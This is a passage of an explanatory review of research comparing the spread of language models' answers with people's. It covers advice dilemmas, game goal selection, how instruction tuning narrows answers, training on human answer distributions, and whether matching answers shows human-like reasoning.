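The pooled ratings of all eight models were closer to people's ratings than single models' ratings were, but still much further away than the new participants' ratings. Pooling can't add the ratings near the middle of the scale that none of the models gives often.

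The researchers also tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same 30 items. It typically gave an item the same rating in all 30 runs. At low and medium effort its output was always ten tokens long, so it was probably answering without reasoning. They left it out of their main results for this reason, and these results are weak evidence about how much newer models vary when they reason.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

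Models also give uniform answers when people ask them for advice. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,262 dilemmas based on psychological questionnaires. In one, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as their panicking team and asks whether to admit it. Ten people chose between two actions for each dilemma. Each of 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words, and another model sorted the replies by the action they recommended.

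On dilemmas that split people evenly, a model recommended the same action in more than 91 per cent of its replies on average. This is far more uniform than chance would explain. In 20 coin tosses, the more common side comes up 59 per cent of the time on average.

Using several companies' models did not restore much variety. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten models from different families, average agreement was at least 83 per cent, regardless of how divided people were. By comparison, average agreement among ten coin tosses would be 62 per cent. So a person who asks a second chatbot is likely to get the same advice.

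The prompts required the models to commit to one action, so a model couldn't answer "it depends." This may hide some uncertainty, although people also had to choose. Taubenfeld and colleagues are concerned that a model with millions of users pushes all of them the same way on questions that divide people, but they don't recommend that chatbots give advice at random in proportion to public opinion.

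Models can also be wrong about what most people would advise. On dilemmas where at least eight of the ten people agreed, some of the strongest models favoured the opposite action 15 to 20 per cent of the time. More varied answers would not fix this, because the model leans towards the action most people rejected.

### Choosing goals in a game

In the studies described so far, each answer was a single response to a single question. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game of 144 rounds in which players set their own goals. In each round, the player picked one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. Players got no reward for learning any particular recipe, but a surprise test at the end covered all six.

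The study compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur. People tried many potions, and the entropy of their choices averaged 2.4 bits, close to the maximum of 2.6 for six options. Most models had lower entropy. GPT-5 and Qwen3 tended to find an easy recipe and repeat it. They brewed potions successfully more often than people during the game, but their scores dropped sharply in the test.

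Runs of the same model also differed less from each other than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people on several measures, including how often it chose easy potions, but its scores were more uniform than people's. Centaur also differed substantially from people, despite being trained on psychology experiments.

Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a prompt telling the model to act as a human participant helped much. The prompt described the conditions of the original experiment and said that the participants were students, but it was the same in every run, so it added no variation between runs. The researchers' conclusions also held when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the on-screen version that people had used.

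### What counts as reasonable?

Legal questions are a partial exception. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked about 25 quantities that matter in law, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of their 500 participants gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave the ideal amount. The researchers put the "reasonable" version to 26 models, 20 times each.

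The models' typical answers were often close to people's. For the length of a police traffic stop, the median was 12 minutes for people and 15 for the models. But on some questions the models answered a matter of judgement with a fixed rule, as with the landlord's notice, where most of them gave 24 hours.

The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions. The test detects a difference in either direction, so people's answers were not necessarily more varied on all 20. For 22 questions, the paper also gives the typical distance of an answer from the median. This distance was smaller for the models than for people on 13 questions, equal on four and larger on five.

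One of the five questions was how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. The median answer was 90 days for the models and 10 for people, and the typical distance from the median was 60 days for the models and 8 for people. Patel and colleagues pooled all 26 models, so their spread includes differences between models. The test also treated the 520 model answers to each question as independent, although they came from only 26 models, which makes the results look more statistically significant than they are.

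### Does instruction tuning reduce variety?

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and to write replies that human raters prefer, a stage often called instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues examined how this second stage affects how closely a model matches people.

One study tested 45 models, none newer than 2025, on 20 datasets that include opinion polls, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100, where 0 is the score for giving every option an equal share. Ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, but more reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower, 39.5, when it reasoned first.

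The researchers then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They grouped the items by how divided people were, measured as the entropy of people's answers divided by the maximum possible entropy. Where people nearly agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided, reached zero at about 0.8 of the maximum entropy, and became a loss beyond that. For example, an item on which people's answers split 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent is just past this point, at 0.82 of the maximum.

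Across the groups, the correlation between people's entropy and the gain was −0.94. It is this strong partly because averaging within groups removes most of the variation between items. In a separate regression on individual items, people's entropy, the dataset and the model together explained only 17 per cent of the variation in total variation distance.

### How training could narrow the answers

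Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each stage of training rewards. Training heavily penalises a base model whenever it gives almost no probability to something that people write. In effect, this minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from people's text to the model, so the model has to cover the whole range of that text.

The second stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for replies that raters like and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best balance between the two gives each answer a a probability of

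q(a) ∝ p(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

where p(a) is the base model's probability, r(a) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The results are then rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose the base model gives four answers with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, exactly matching how often people give them. Raters reward the first answer one unit more than the others, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the probabilities become 88, 7, 4 and 1 per cent. Entropy falls from 1.65 to 0.68 bits. A consistent preference among raters can turn an answer that half of people give into one that the model gives almost nine times in ten.

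This second stage minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the model to the target that the rewards define. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to this direction, because it penalises a model only lightly for leaving out answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since a model flexible enough to match the target exactly would do so whichever direction the training used. Variety is lost if the target itself is too narrow, as in the example, or if the model can't match it fully.

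Training may well steer models towards a narrow range of answers. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, point out that combining many raters' judgements favours the majority's preferences. *PolyAlign* (2026) argues that standard training after the base stage pushes models towards one generic assistant style, even in very different situations.

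Hu and colleagues also found that on questions about manipulating others, belief in conspiracy theories and how funny jokes are, even the best models often predicted the distribution of human answers less accurately than an even spread across the options would. They suspect that safety training makes models less likely to reproduce views that are unusual or disapproved of, even when the task is only to estimate how many people hold them.

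### Separating the benefits from the loss of entropy

The best models in this comparison were all instruction-tuned, which may seem odd if instruction tuning reduces variety. Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to try to separate the effect that instruction tuning has on the score by changing the entropy of the model's distribution from the effect it has in other ways.

The analysis uses two regressions that control for the dataset, the model family and how divided people were. In the first, instruction tuning lowered the model's entropy by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, an increase in entropy from 0 to 1 raised the score by 15.6 points, and instruction tuning raised it by 6.46 points with entropy held constant.

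| Effect of instruction tuning | Points |
|---|---|
| Through lower entropy (−0.11 × 15.6) | −1.74 |
| Direct | +6.46 |
| Total | +4.72 |

(The first figure uses unrounded values.) Hu and colleagues attribute the direct benefit mainly to better instruction-following, including better identifying which group the model should represent. If they are right, training that kept this benefit without reducing entropy would do better than either stage alone.

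The estimates are less certain than they appear in the table, because the researchers measured the two kinds of model differently. They read token probabilities from base models but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages. The direct effect of 6.46 points therefore includes the effect of changing the method. That effect could be large, since the instruction-tuned models they checked scored far worse with token probabilities, in many cases far below zero.

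The analysis also assumes that extra entropy helps equally on every item. But it should help most where people are divided and can do harm where they agree, so 15.6 is at best an average. Because the instruction-tuned models stated percentages, the results describe their predictions about people rather than their own answers.

Comparing Centaur with its base model, Llama 3.1 70B, avoids the change of method, because the researchers treated both as base models. Llama scored 1.2 and Centaur scored 8.5. Unlike instruction tuning, Centaur's extra training on psychology experiments helped most on items where people disagreed. The instruction-tuned version of Llama scored higher overall, at 16.6, mainly because it did so well on items where people agreed.

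### Newer models

Newer models still give less varied answers than people do. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with 20 sources of human data and found that the models often answer too consistently and use too little of the response scale. The researchers, most of whom work for the company Artificial Societies, also varied how much information they gave the models about each simulated respondent. More detailed profiles improved some models' predictions and worsened others'.

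One of their tests compares how often a model repeats its answer to a question with how often the same people repeat theirs. People sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again, so a simulated respondent who never does is not a faithful copy. The test gives a standard for repeated sampling, which one answer per person can't provide.

Too little variety also distorts simulated experiments. Psychologists often report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose a message raises people's ratings by 5 points and the ratings have a standard deviation of 20, so d is 0.25. If a model reproduces the 5-point increase but its ratings have a standard deviation of only 5, d is 1, four times the human value.

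Ye and colleagues found errors larger than this in November 2026, when they compared simulated and real results for 25 effects from eight studies. The average error in d was between 1.25 and 3.90 for leading general-purpose models. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, so the errors were bigger than most effects the models might be asked to predict.

### Training on human distributions

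If training narrows a model's answers, different training might widen them. Nelson Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, using some 1,500 Pew survey questions. The training target was the share of people who gave each answer, instead of only the most popular answer. On one question, for example, 54 per cent of people called more spending on education a top priority, 34 per cent called it important but not a top priority, 8 per cent called it a lower priority, and 4 per cent opposed it.

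For each question, the training minimises the cross-entropy between people's shares pᵢ and the model's probabilities qᵢ:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The cross-entropy between people's answers and the model's equals the entropy of people's answers, which is fixed, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from people to the model. It is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it, and much higher when the model puts all its probability on the majority answer.

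Jo set aside 15 per cent of the questions for the final test. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| Original model, one temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Original model, best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained model, questions seen in training | 0.12 |
| Trained model, new questions | 0.13 |

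The trained model did almost as well on new questions as on those it had seen. Choosing the best temperature for each question gives a slightly smaller distance, but requires people's answers to that question, so it can't be used to predict them.

Using a single temperature for all questions gives more than half of the improvement (0.05 out of 0.09). Changing the temperature can't change which answer is most likely, so this part comes only from making the model less confident. The rest of the improvement suggests that training also taught the model something about which answers people prefer. But surveys often include similar questions with the same options, and Jo split the questions at random, so some of the new questions may have closely resembled ones in the training set.

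To test transfer between topics, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The distance between the model's answers and people's fell for every pair of topics except one. Some of the largest gains were from politics to trust in institutions, and from technology companies and AI to the culture around technology. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related. But a less confident model would come closer to people on almost any topic, and the comparison doesn't separate this general benefit from real transfer. The differences between pairs are better evidence of transfer than the improvement across nearly all of them.

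Open-ended questions proved harder. Jo also used questions from the American game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." After training on a tenth of the questions, the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's answers on new questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. On a fifth of the new questions, none of the model's answers matched any that people gave, down from about 30 per cent before training.

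### What training can damage

The training had mixed effects on the model's other abilities. On a test of general knowledge, the model did worse on almost all of the topics Jo shows after the survey training, but better after the *Family Feud* training. Jo suggests two explanations, neither of which has been tested. Learning to spread probability over answer letters may have made the model less confident in its choice of letter on other multiple-choice tests, and the game-show questions may have contained useful general knowledge.

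The *Family Feud* training also harmed the model's creative writing. About one story in three stopped too early, and the model often told the first half of a joke without the punchline. The most likely cause is that its training answers were only a few words long, so it learned to stop early. If so, the short format caused the damage, not the training to match people's distribution of answers. Training a second model in the same format on only the most popular answer to each question would test this. The training made the model's jokes more varied, but the model repeated stories about a girl in a village more often.

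These results come from one very small model, and larger ones may lose less. They still show that a researcher who trains a model to match people's answers should check its other abilities too, especially if it also has to explain its answers or take part in a conversation.

### Training when individual answers are not available

Many experiments publish only averages and standard deviations, so Ye and colleagues created artificial respondents whose answers reproduced the published averages, standard deviations and effects. They trained a model called Chiron on these answers, along with real questionnaires and personal writing. Chiron's average error was 0.22 on the 25 effects on which the general-purpose models' average errors were at least 1.25. The researchers had kept the studies that produced these effects out of the training data, so Chiron had not simply memorised them.

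Two sets of answers can have the same average and standard deviation but different distributions. Suppose half of people choose 2 on a five-point scale and half choose 4. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. Both stay the same if three-quarters choose 3, an eighth choose 1 and an eighth choose 5. Yet the two groups have no answer in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1. A model trained on artificial respondents built from summary figures could therefore learn the right amount of variety but the wrong distribution of answers.

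### What a match can still show after training

When a model has been trained on people's answers to a question, matching those answers shows only that the training worked, as with GPT-4o on the 11–20 money request game. A match on new questions is more useful because it shows that people's answers to them can be partly predicted from their answers to other questions. Someone who wants to estimate a survey result may not need to know more than that.

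A model trained on human answers is much weaker evidence about how human-like mistakes arise, because the researcher has supplied the pattern. If a model without this training chooses the same wrong answers as people, something in its ordinary training must have led it to them. A model trained on human answers can still show how far the pattern extends beyond its training data. Centaur's poor match with people in the potion game suggests that even broad training on psychology experiments may not carry over to a new kind of task.

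In experiments, too, passing an equivalence test supports agreement only within the chosen margin, according to *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026). The direction of the effect, its size and its transfer to another use each need separate evidence. Suppose a message changes people's answers by 3 points and the margin is 5 points. With precise enough data, a simulation that always predicts no effect would pass.

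A narrower margin would rule this simulation out, but the human data may be too imprecise for one. If the human effect has a standard error of 2 points, no independent simulation can pass the test with a margin below about 3.3 points (1.645 × 2), however many times the model is run. Training can improve the simulation, but using a margin below that limit would still require a larger human study.

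Training on the share of people who gave each answer, one question at a time, also can't teach a model which answers tend to come from the same person. The model could match the human shares on every question and still not learn which answers go together.

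## Does a matching distribution show that a model reasons like people?

A matching distribution alone is weak evidence that a model reasons like people, because very different processes can produce the same shares of answers. The evidence is stronger if the match also holds on new items and if the model's answers change as people's do when researchers alter the problem. A mismatch needs equally careful interpretation, since the model may simply make fewer mistakes than people, or researchers may have questioned it differently.

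### Three ways to get a 60/40 split

Suppose 60 per cent of people say yes to a yes-or-no item, and a model also says yes in 60 per cent of its sessions. Each person might have a 60 per cent chance of saying yes, or everyone might have a fixed opinion. The model might also have learned the published result, as GPT-4o did in the 11–20 game. The totals for this one item are the same in all these cases.

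Asking the same people twice separates wavering from fixed opinions. If everyone wavers, a person gives the same answer both times with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent. If everyone has a fixed opinion, the figure is 100 per cent. In general,

repeat rate = μ² + (1 − μ)² + 2 Var(p)

where p is one person's chance of saying yes, μ is the average of p over all the people, and Var(p) is its variance. The more people differ from one another, the more often they repeat their own answers. They may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it, so the researcher should leave some time between the two questions.

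Asking a model the same item again doesn't show whether it has memorised the result. Every session starts afresh, so a model that says yes 60 per cent of the time will give the same answer in two sessions 52 per cent of the time, whatever the reason for the 60 per cent. New items are a better test, as they are for models trained on human answers. But even a model that matches people on new items may have learned from human writing which answers people tend to give, without going through the reasoning that leads people to them.

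### When does a good fit count as evidence?

Psychologists met this problem long before language models, in theories whose adjustable numbers let them fit many different results. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argue that a close fit is not enough to support such a theory. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and how likely those results were in the first place. In *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, Vanpaemel (2020) similarly requires that the theory has passed a test it could plausibly have failed.

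A language model's temperature is an adjustable number of this kind. If a model answers yes 90 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, a researcher can get any share between 50 and 100 per cent by changing the temperature. A temperature of about 5.4 gives 60 per cent, so a match on one item shows nothing if the researcher was free to choose the temperature. Trying many prompts creates the same problem, because if each of 20 prompts has an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a match by luck, at least one will do so 88 per cent of the time. Researchers can address both problems by choosing the temperature and prompt on some items and testing them on others.

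A match with a small human sample rules out very little, and even a precise match supports shared reasoning only if other explanations made the match less likely than shared reasoning did. Suppose shared reasoning and a rival explanation seem equally plausible. If shared reasoning would produce a match 90 per cent of the time and the rival would do so 80 per cent of the time, a match raises the probability of shared reasoning only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the rival would produce a match just 10 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 90 per cent.

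The most useful items are those on which competing explanations predict different answers. Adding "not" to the rule in the Wason selection task made two explanations of the same error predict different answers. More items of the original kind would not have distinguished between those explanations, however many people answered them.

### The same answers from a different process

The claim that a model reasons like people is about how it reaches its answers. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what problem a system solves, what representations and steps it uses, and how its physical parts carry them out. Response distributions mainly describe a system's output on each problem. As Ying and colleagues note, a system could give human-like answers using representations quite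 unlike people's.

For example, one pupil may work out 7 × 8 by repeated addition while another remembers it from a table. Both answer 56. Asking them for 7 × 23, which isn't in the table, would reveal the difference.

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much more sweeping argument. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to create a human-like system by machine learning. Dr Ingenia has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The system only has to do somewhat better than chance at choosing behaviour that people might show. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof that even this task is intractable, meaning that the computation it requires soon becomes impossibly large as situations get more complex. They conclude that any AI system that engineers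 create in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of human cognition.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) replies that the same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify pictures like those in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Computers do learn this, so the proof must be wrong somewhere. The paper also points out that the proof concerns the worst possible case, and that a repaired version would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for how each learning system finds some patterns easier to learn than others.

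But van Rooij and colleagues also argue, without relying on the proof, that many algorithms could behave enough like people while differing from human cognition. Finding one that matches people's answers therefore doesn't show that people use it. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 follow-up, criticises the habit of mistaking AI systems for theories of the mind. An article from Radboud University about this work compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood what caused them.

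Shared mistakes are the best evidence against this objection. A correct answer is little evidence of the method used, because any sound method leads to it, but there are usually many ways to be wrong. Suppose ten items each have three wrong options, one of which people choose most often. A model that picked wrong options at random would choose the most popular one on all ten items once in 59,049 attempts on average.

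Even when chance is ruled out, a match can have causes other than shared reasoning. A hurried reader and a program that only counts matching words might both choose a wrong option because it repeats words from the question. Models also learn from text that contains people's mistakes, and may repeat them. To test for such causes, researchers can change a problem's wording without changing its logic, or examine the model's internal computations while it answers.

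### What can a mismatch mean?

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against concluding too much from differences between people and machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may only be because they can't control their hands well. They look for longer, as if surprised, at an object that floats without support, so they seem to know something about gravity that their usual behaviour doesn't show.

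Some differences remain after researchers remove such obstacles. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and children differ in competence.

Firestone recommends giving machines the limits people have, and people the limits machines have, and adapting the task to each where necessary. The article is mainly about recognising images, but the advice also applies to reasoning problems. If people have 30 seconds and no paper while a model writes thousands of words before answering, the comparison doesn't show how they would differ under similar conditions. A model that has to answer with a single letter may also fail on a problem it could solve in writing. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the extra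 demands of a task can hide what a model can do.

Two systems that reason in much the same way can also have different answer distributions because one is more accurate. Suppose that people and a model both use either a shortcut, which leads to the wrong answer B, or a careful check, which leads to the correct answer A. People take the shortcut on 60 per cent of attempts and the model on 10 per cent. The total variation distance between their answers is 0.50, although they use the same two methods. Similarly, in the syllogism experiments, versions of a single program gave different answers depending on how often they searched for counterexamples.

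Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which are as accurate as people, from human-like systems, which also make similar errors and show similar uncertainty.

Sampling a narrow group of people or testing only one model with one prompt can also cause a mismatch. Different groups of people may reason differently, as they did in the 11–20 game.

Some studies compare models with an answer key rather than with people. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine tests of common sense and social understanding. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7 per cent of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A model that disagrees with the key may therefore be closer to people than one that always follows it. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the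 term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

### Shared errors in everyday reasoning

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared the errors of people and models and also experimented on the models' internals. They wrote 433 short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers, and collected answers from 142 people and 46 models. In one type of problem, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. Respondents say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move Ali or the painting.

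People were right 71 per cent of the time overall, and their accuracy depended on details that should not matter. On compass problems, they were right 58 per cent of the time when the object was nearby, like a painting, and 64 per cent when it was distant, like a city. Some effects were much larger. In another problem, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79 per cent of people correctly chose colder. When the problem mentioned a stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 per cent chose colder.

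Many of the same problems were hard for the models. Google's Gemma 4 12B matched people best, and was right 61 per cent of the time. Studdiford and Lupyan divided the problems into 22 groups by topic and type of question. Across the groups, the correlation between people's accuracy and the strength of the model's preference for the correct answer was 0.89. On single problems, the link between models and people hardly weakened when the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were and how predictable the text was to GPT-2, a much older model.

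The correlation between people and Gemma was weaker, at 0.40, on a further set of problems in which only the objects changed, as with the coffee and the stew. A high correlation between group averages can arise because some kinds of problem are hard for both people and the model, even if they fail on different examples.

More accurate models matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 per cent, avoiding mistakes that people made. Higher accuracy can produce this kind of mismatch, so the mismatch doesn't show that these models use a completely different method from people.

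To check that people weren't just guessing, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and later repeated the questions that each person had answered incorrectly. People tended to make the same mistakes again and often justified them. The correlation between first and second scores was 0.60, and the odds of a wrong second answer were 3.84 times as high after a wrong first answer. This odds ratio is hard to interpret because calculating it requires repeating questions that people got right as well as those they got wrong, and the paper describes repeating only the ones they got wrong. The paper also gives the size of the group as 70 people in one place and 49 in another.

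Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of the question. People who hear about a stew and a stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, because stories usually mention details that matter. If so, the answer key is too strict. Models could have learned the same convention from text. This would still be an interesting similarity, but not a shared failure to reason about cause and effect.

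### Removing parts of the model

Studdiford and Lupyan then asked which parts of the models produced the human-like answers. They studied attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Changing "painting" to "mountain" in the compass problem doesn't change the correct answer, so a head that responds strongly to this change is sensitive to content. Changing "north" to "south" reverses the correct answer, so a head that responds mainly to that change is sensitive to the abstract relation.

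To measure these responses, the researchers recorded a head's activity while the model read the altered problem and inserted it while the model read the original. The effect of the swap is

effect = L(original) − L(original with the swapped activity)

where L is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. They averaged such effects over 2,730 pairs of problems and ranked the heads by the difference between the two kinds of sensitivity. Finally, they switched off the most content-sensitive heads and measured how well the model's remaining preferences matched people's accuracy.

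The match fell quickly. Switching off the attention heads most sensitive to abstract relations did less damage than switching off heads at random. This pattern held on average across 15 models, and for Gemma on problems that differed only in their objects. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns in a problem's content, and that people probably do much the same. They don't deny that models and people can also represent abstract relations.

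This is better evidence than a matching total because it shows which parts of the model the match depends on. But the experiment intervened only on models, so the claim about people still depends on the similarity between their answers and the models' answers. A different mechanism in the brain could also produce that similarity.

The damage to the models may also have been partly general. Switching off content-sensitive heads reduced accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen heads did. But the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where a fault can affect everything that follows, and the researchers did not match the random heads by layer. The problems that differ only in their objects are also a limited test, because the correct answer is the same within each set. Any variation in people's accuracy there must be due to content or noise, so a part of the model that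 ignores content could not have predicted it.

### Rewriting mistakes as programs

Mistakes are more informative when people can answer in any way they like. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Solvers draw their answers cell by cell, so a huge number of wrong answers are possible. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which mistaken rule each wrong answer followed.

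One puzzle asks the solver to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people instead coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. To find such rules automatically, the researchers gave a Gemini model a short program for the correct rule and asked it to edit a few lines so that the program would produce the wrong answer. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched that answer, allowing for a cell or two of difference in larger grids.

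After the researchers removed likely slips and copied grids, the method reproduced 49 per cent of people's remaining wrong answers. It reproduced 52 to 63 per cent of the errors made by the models Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was tested at three levels of reasoning effort. So about half of the mistakes made by people and by each model were close to the correct rule, at least when rules are written in the language of these programs.

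People's mistaken rules tended to be too simple. On the puzzles with hand-written correct programs, the programs for wrong answers were 19 per cent shorter than the correct ones. Some of this difference comes from the method, which can remove lines but can't lengthen a program. But the same method shortened the programs by only 5 per cent when applied to correct answers. The models' mistaken rules were also too simple, especially when gpt-oss-120b had little time to reason.

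People and models also adopted rules that fit only some of the examples. Such rules explained about a fifth of people's reproduced errors. In the comparison with models, they explained 20 per cent of the reproduced errors of gpt-oss-120b at low effort and 40 per cent of Qwen's. People's partial rules were more likely to fit the first examples than the last. This might mean that people stop checking too soon, or only that puzzle designers put simple examples first. Of the four model configurations, only gpt-oss-120b at high effort showed the same tendency.

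LeGris and colleagues trained three classifiers to tell human mistakes from model mistakes using the programs, on 56 puzzles that people and every model configuration had got wrong at least once. Given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, the classifiers would correctly tell them apart 65 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Models were more likely to add an arithmetic step, such as doubling a number, while people were more likely to leave out a single drawing or colouring step.

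The classifiers did worse on the two configurations that were more accurate than people, scoring 57 to 63 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing. This is compatible with Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that more accurate models match people less, because they compared accuracy across problems, while the classifiers compared only mistakes. A model can make fewer mistakes than people and still make similar ones. More accurate models also provide fewer errors for a classifier to learn from, so its failure to tell their errors from people's is weak evidence that the errors are the same.

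People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and each model configuration's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between configurations. People and models can therefore make similar kinds of mistakes even when they differ in which puzzles they find hard.

The programs have the same weakness as a matching distribution, because a program can reproduce an answer without being the rule that led to it. The method typically found two different programs for each human error. When LeGris and colleagues tested it on 148 artificial errors with known causes, it recovered the exact program in about two-thirds of cases and identified the type of error in at most 76 per cent. The language of the programs was designed for solving the puzzles, not for describing thought. The researchers also make clear that a program describes the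 rule someone may have applied, not how they arrived at it.

### Fitting one cognitive model to people and language models

Another approach is to fit the same equations to people and language models and compare the fitted values. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) does this using a game that separates gathering evidence from using it. Each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player has between two and 15 presses, with some buttons blocked in each round, and must then identify the button that usually shows red.

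Each result changes the odds in a known way. A red light makes it 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely, relative to any other button, that this is the unusual one. After three reds from one button and no evidence about the others, the odds are 5.8 to 1 against each other button, so its probability is 66 per cent. The researchers' equations allow players to depart from this ideal:

hₜ = (1 − β) hₜ₋₁ + Δhₜ

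belief in button i = e^(κhᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(κhⱼ)

Here h is the accumulated evidence for each button, on a logarithmic scale, and Δh is the evidence from the latest press. The memory setting β is zero for a player who weighs all the evidence equally, positive for one who is forgetful, and negative for one who gives early evidence too much weight. κ controls how decisively the player acts on the evidence. After the three reds, the player's belief in the leading button would be 25 per cent at κ = 0, 66 per cent at κ = 1 and over 98 per cent at κ = 3. Two more settings cover a preference for particular buttons and the tendency to press blocked ones.

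These settings can't be told apart from a single game. With β = 0.5, three reds in a row count as only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 reds, but a forgetful player with κ = 1.71 would still choose the leading button 66 per cent of the time, the same as a player with perfect memory and κ = 1. Their choices would differ if the reds came early and the players then tried other buttons. The researchers therefore needed many games with different sequences of evidence, and they had 100 from each of 46 people and more than 55,000 from language models.

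People found the right button about 61 per cent of the time, and the best language model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. With more reasoning, most models weighed the evidence more evenly and acted on it more decisively, which brought them closer to skilled human players. In this game, reasoning models resembled people more closely than models given extra training on human choices did.

When gathering evidence, however, the best quarter of human players chose which buttons to press much better than any language model did, and extended reasoning helped the models only slightly. The models' next press depended less on the evidence they had already seen than people's did. Comparing only the final choices would have hidden this difference, because a model can make up for poor evidence by using it well.

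The fitted equations could reproduce the main features of the players' behaviour, which is a useful check. But because they have several adjustable parameters, they could also describe players whose inner workings are quite different. Some of the similarity may also reflect skill. There is one best way to combine the evidence, so people and models will behave more alike as they approach it, whatever method they use. Similar departures from the best strategy would be stronger evidence of shared reasoning than similar success.

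### Changing what people want to believe

Researchers can also test whether something that changes people's reasoning has the same effect on a model. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated, with language models, four studies of motivated reasoning, in which people's wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how they judge the evidence. In one of the original studies, Americans gave their opinion of an energy law. Expecting to have to justify their party affiliation moved people towards their party's position, but expecting to have to justify their opinion of the law made no difference.

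The four original studies had 8,558 participants in total and 73 experimental conditions, each a combination of information and instructions. Pate and colleagues gave the same materials to ten models and used Kendall's tau to compare the models' average answers with people's. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of conditions that people and the model put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

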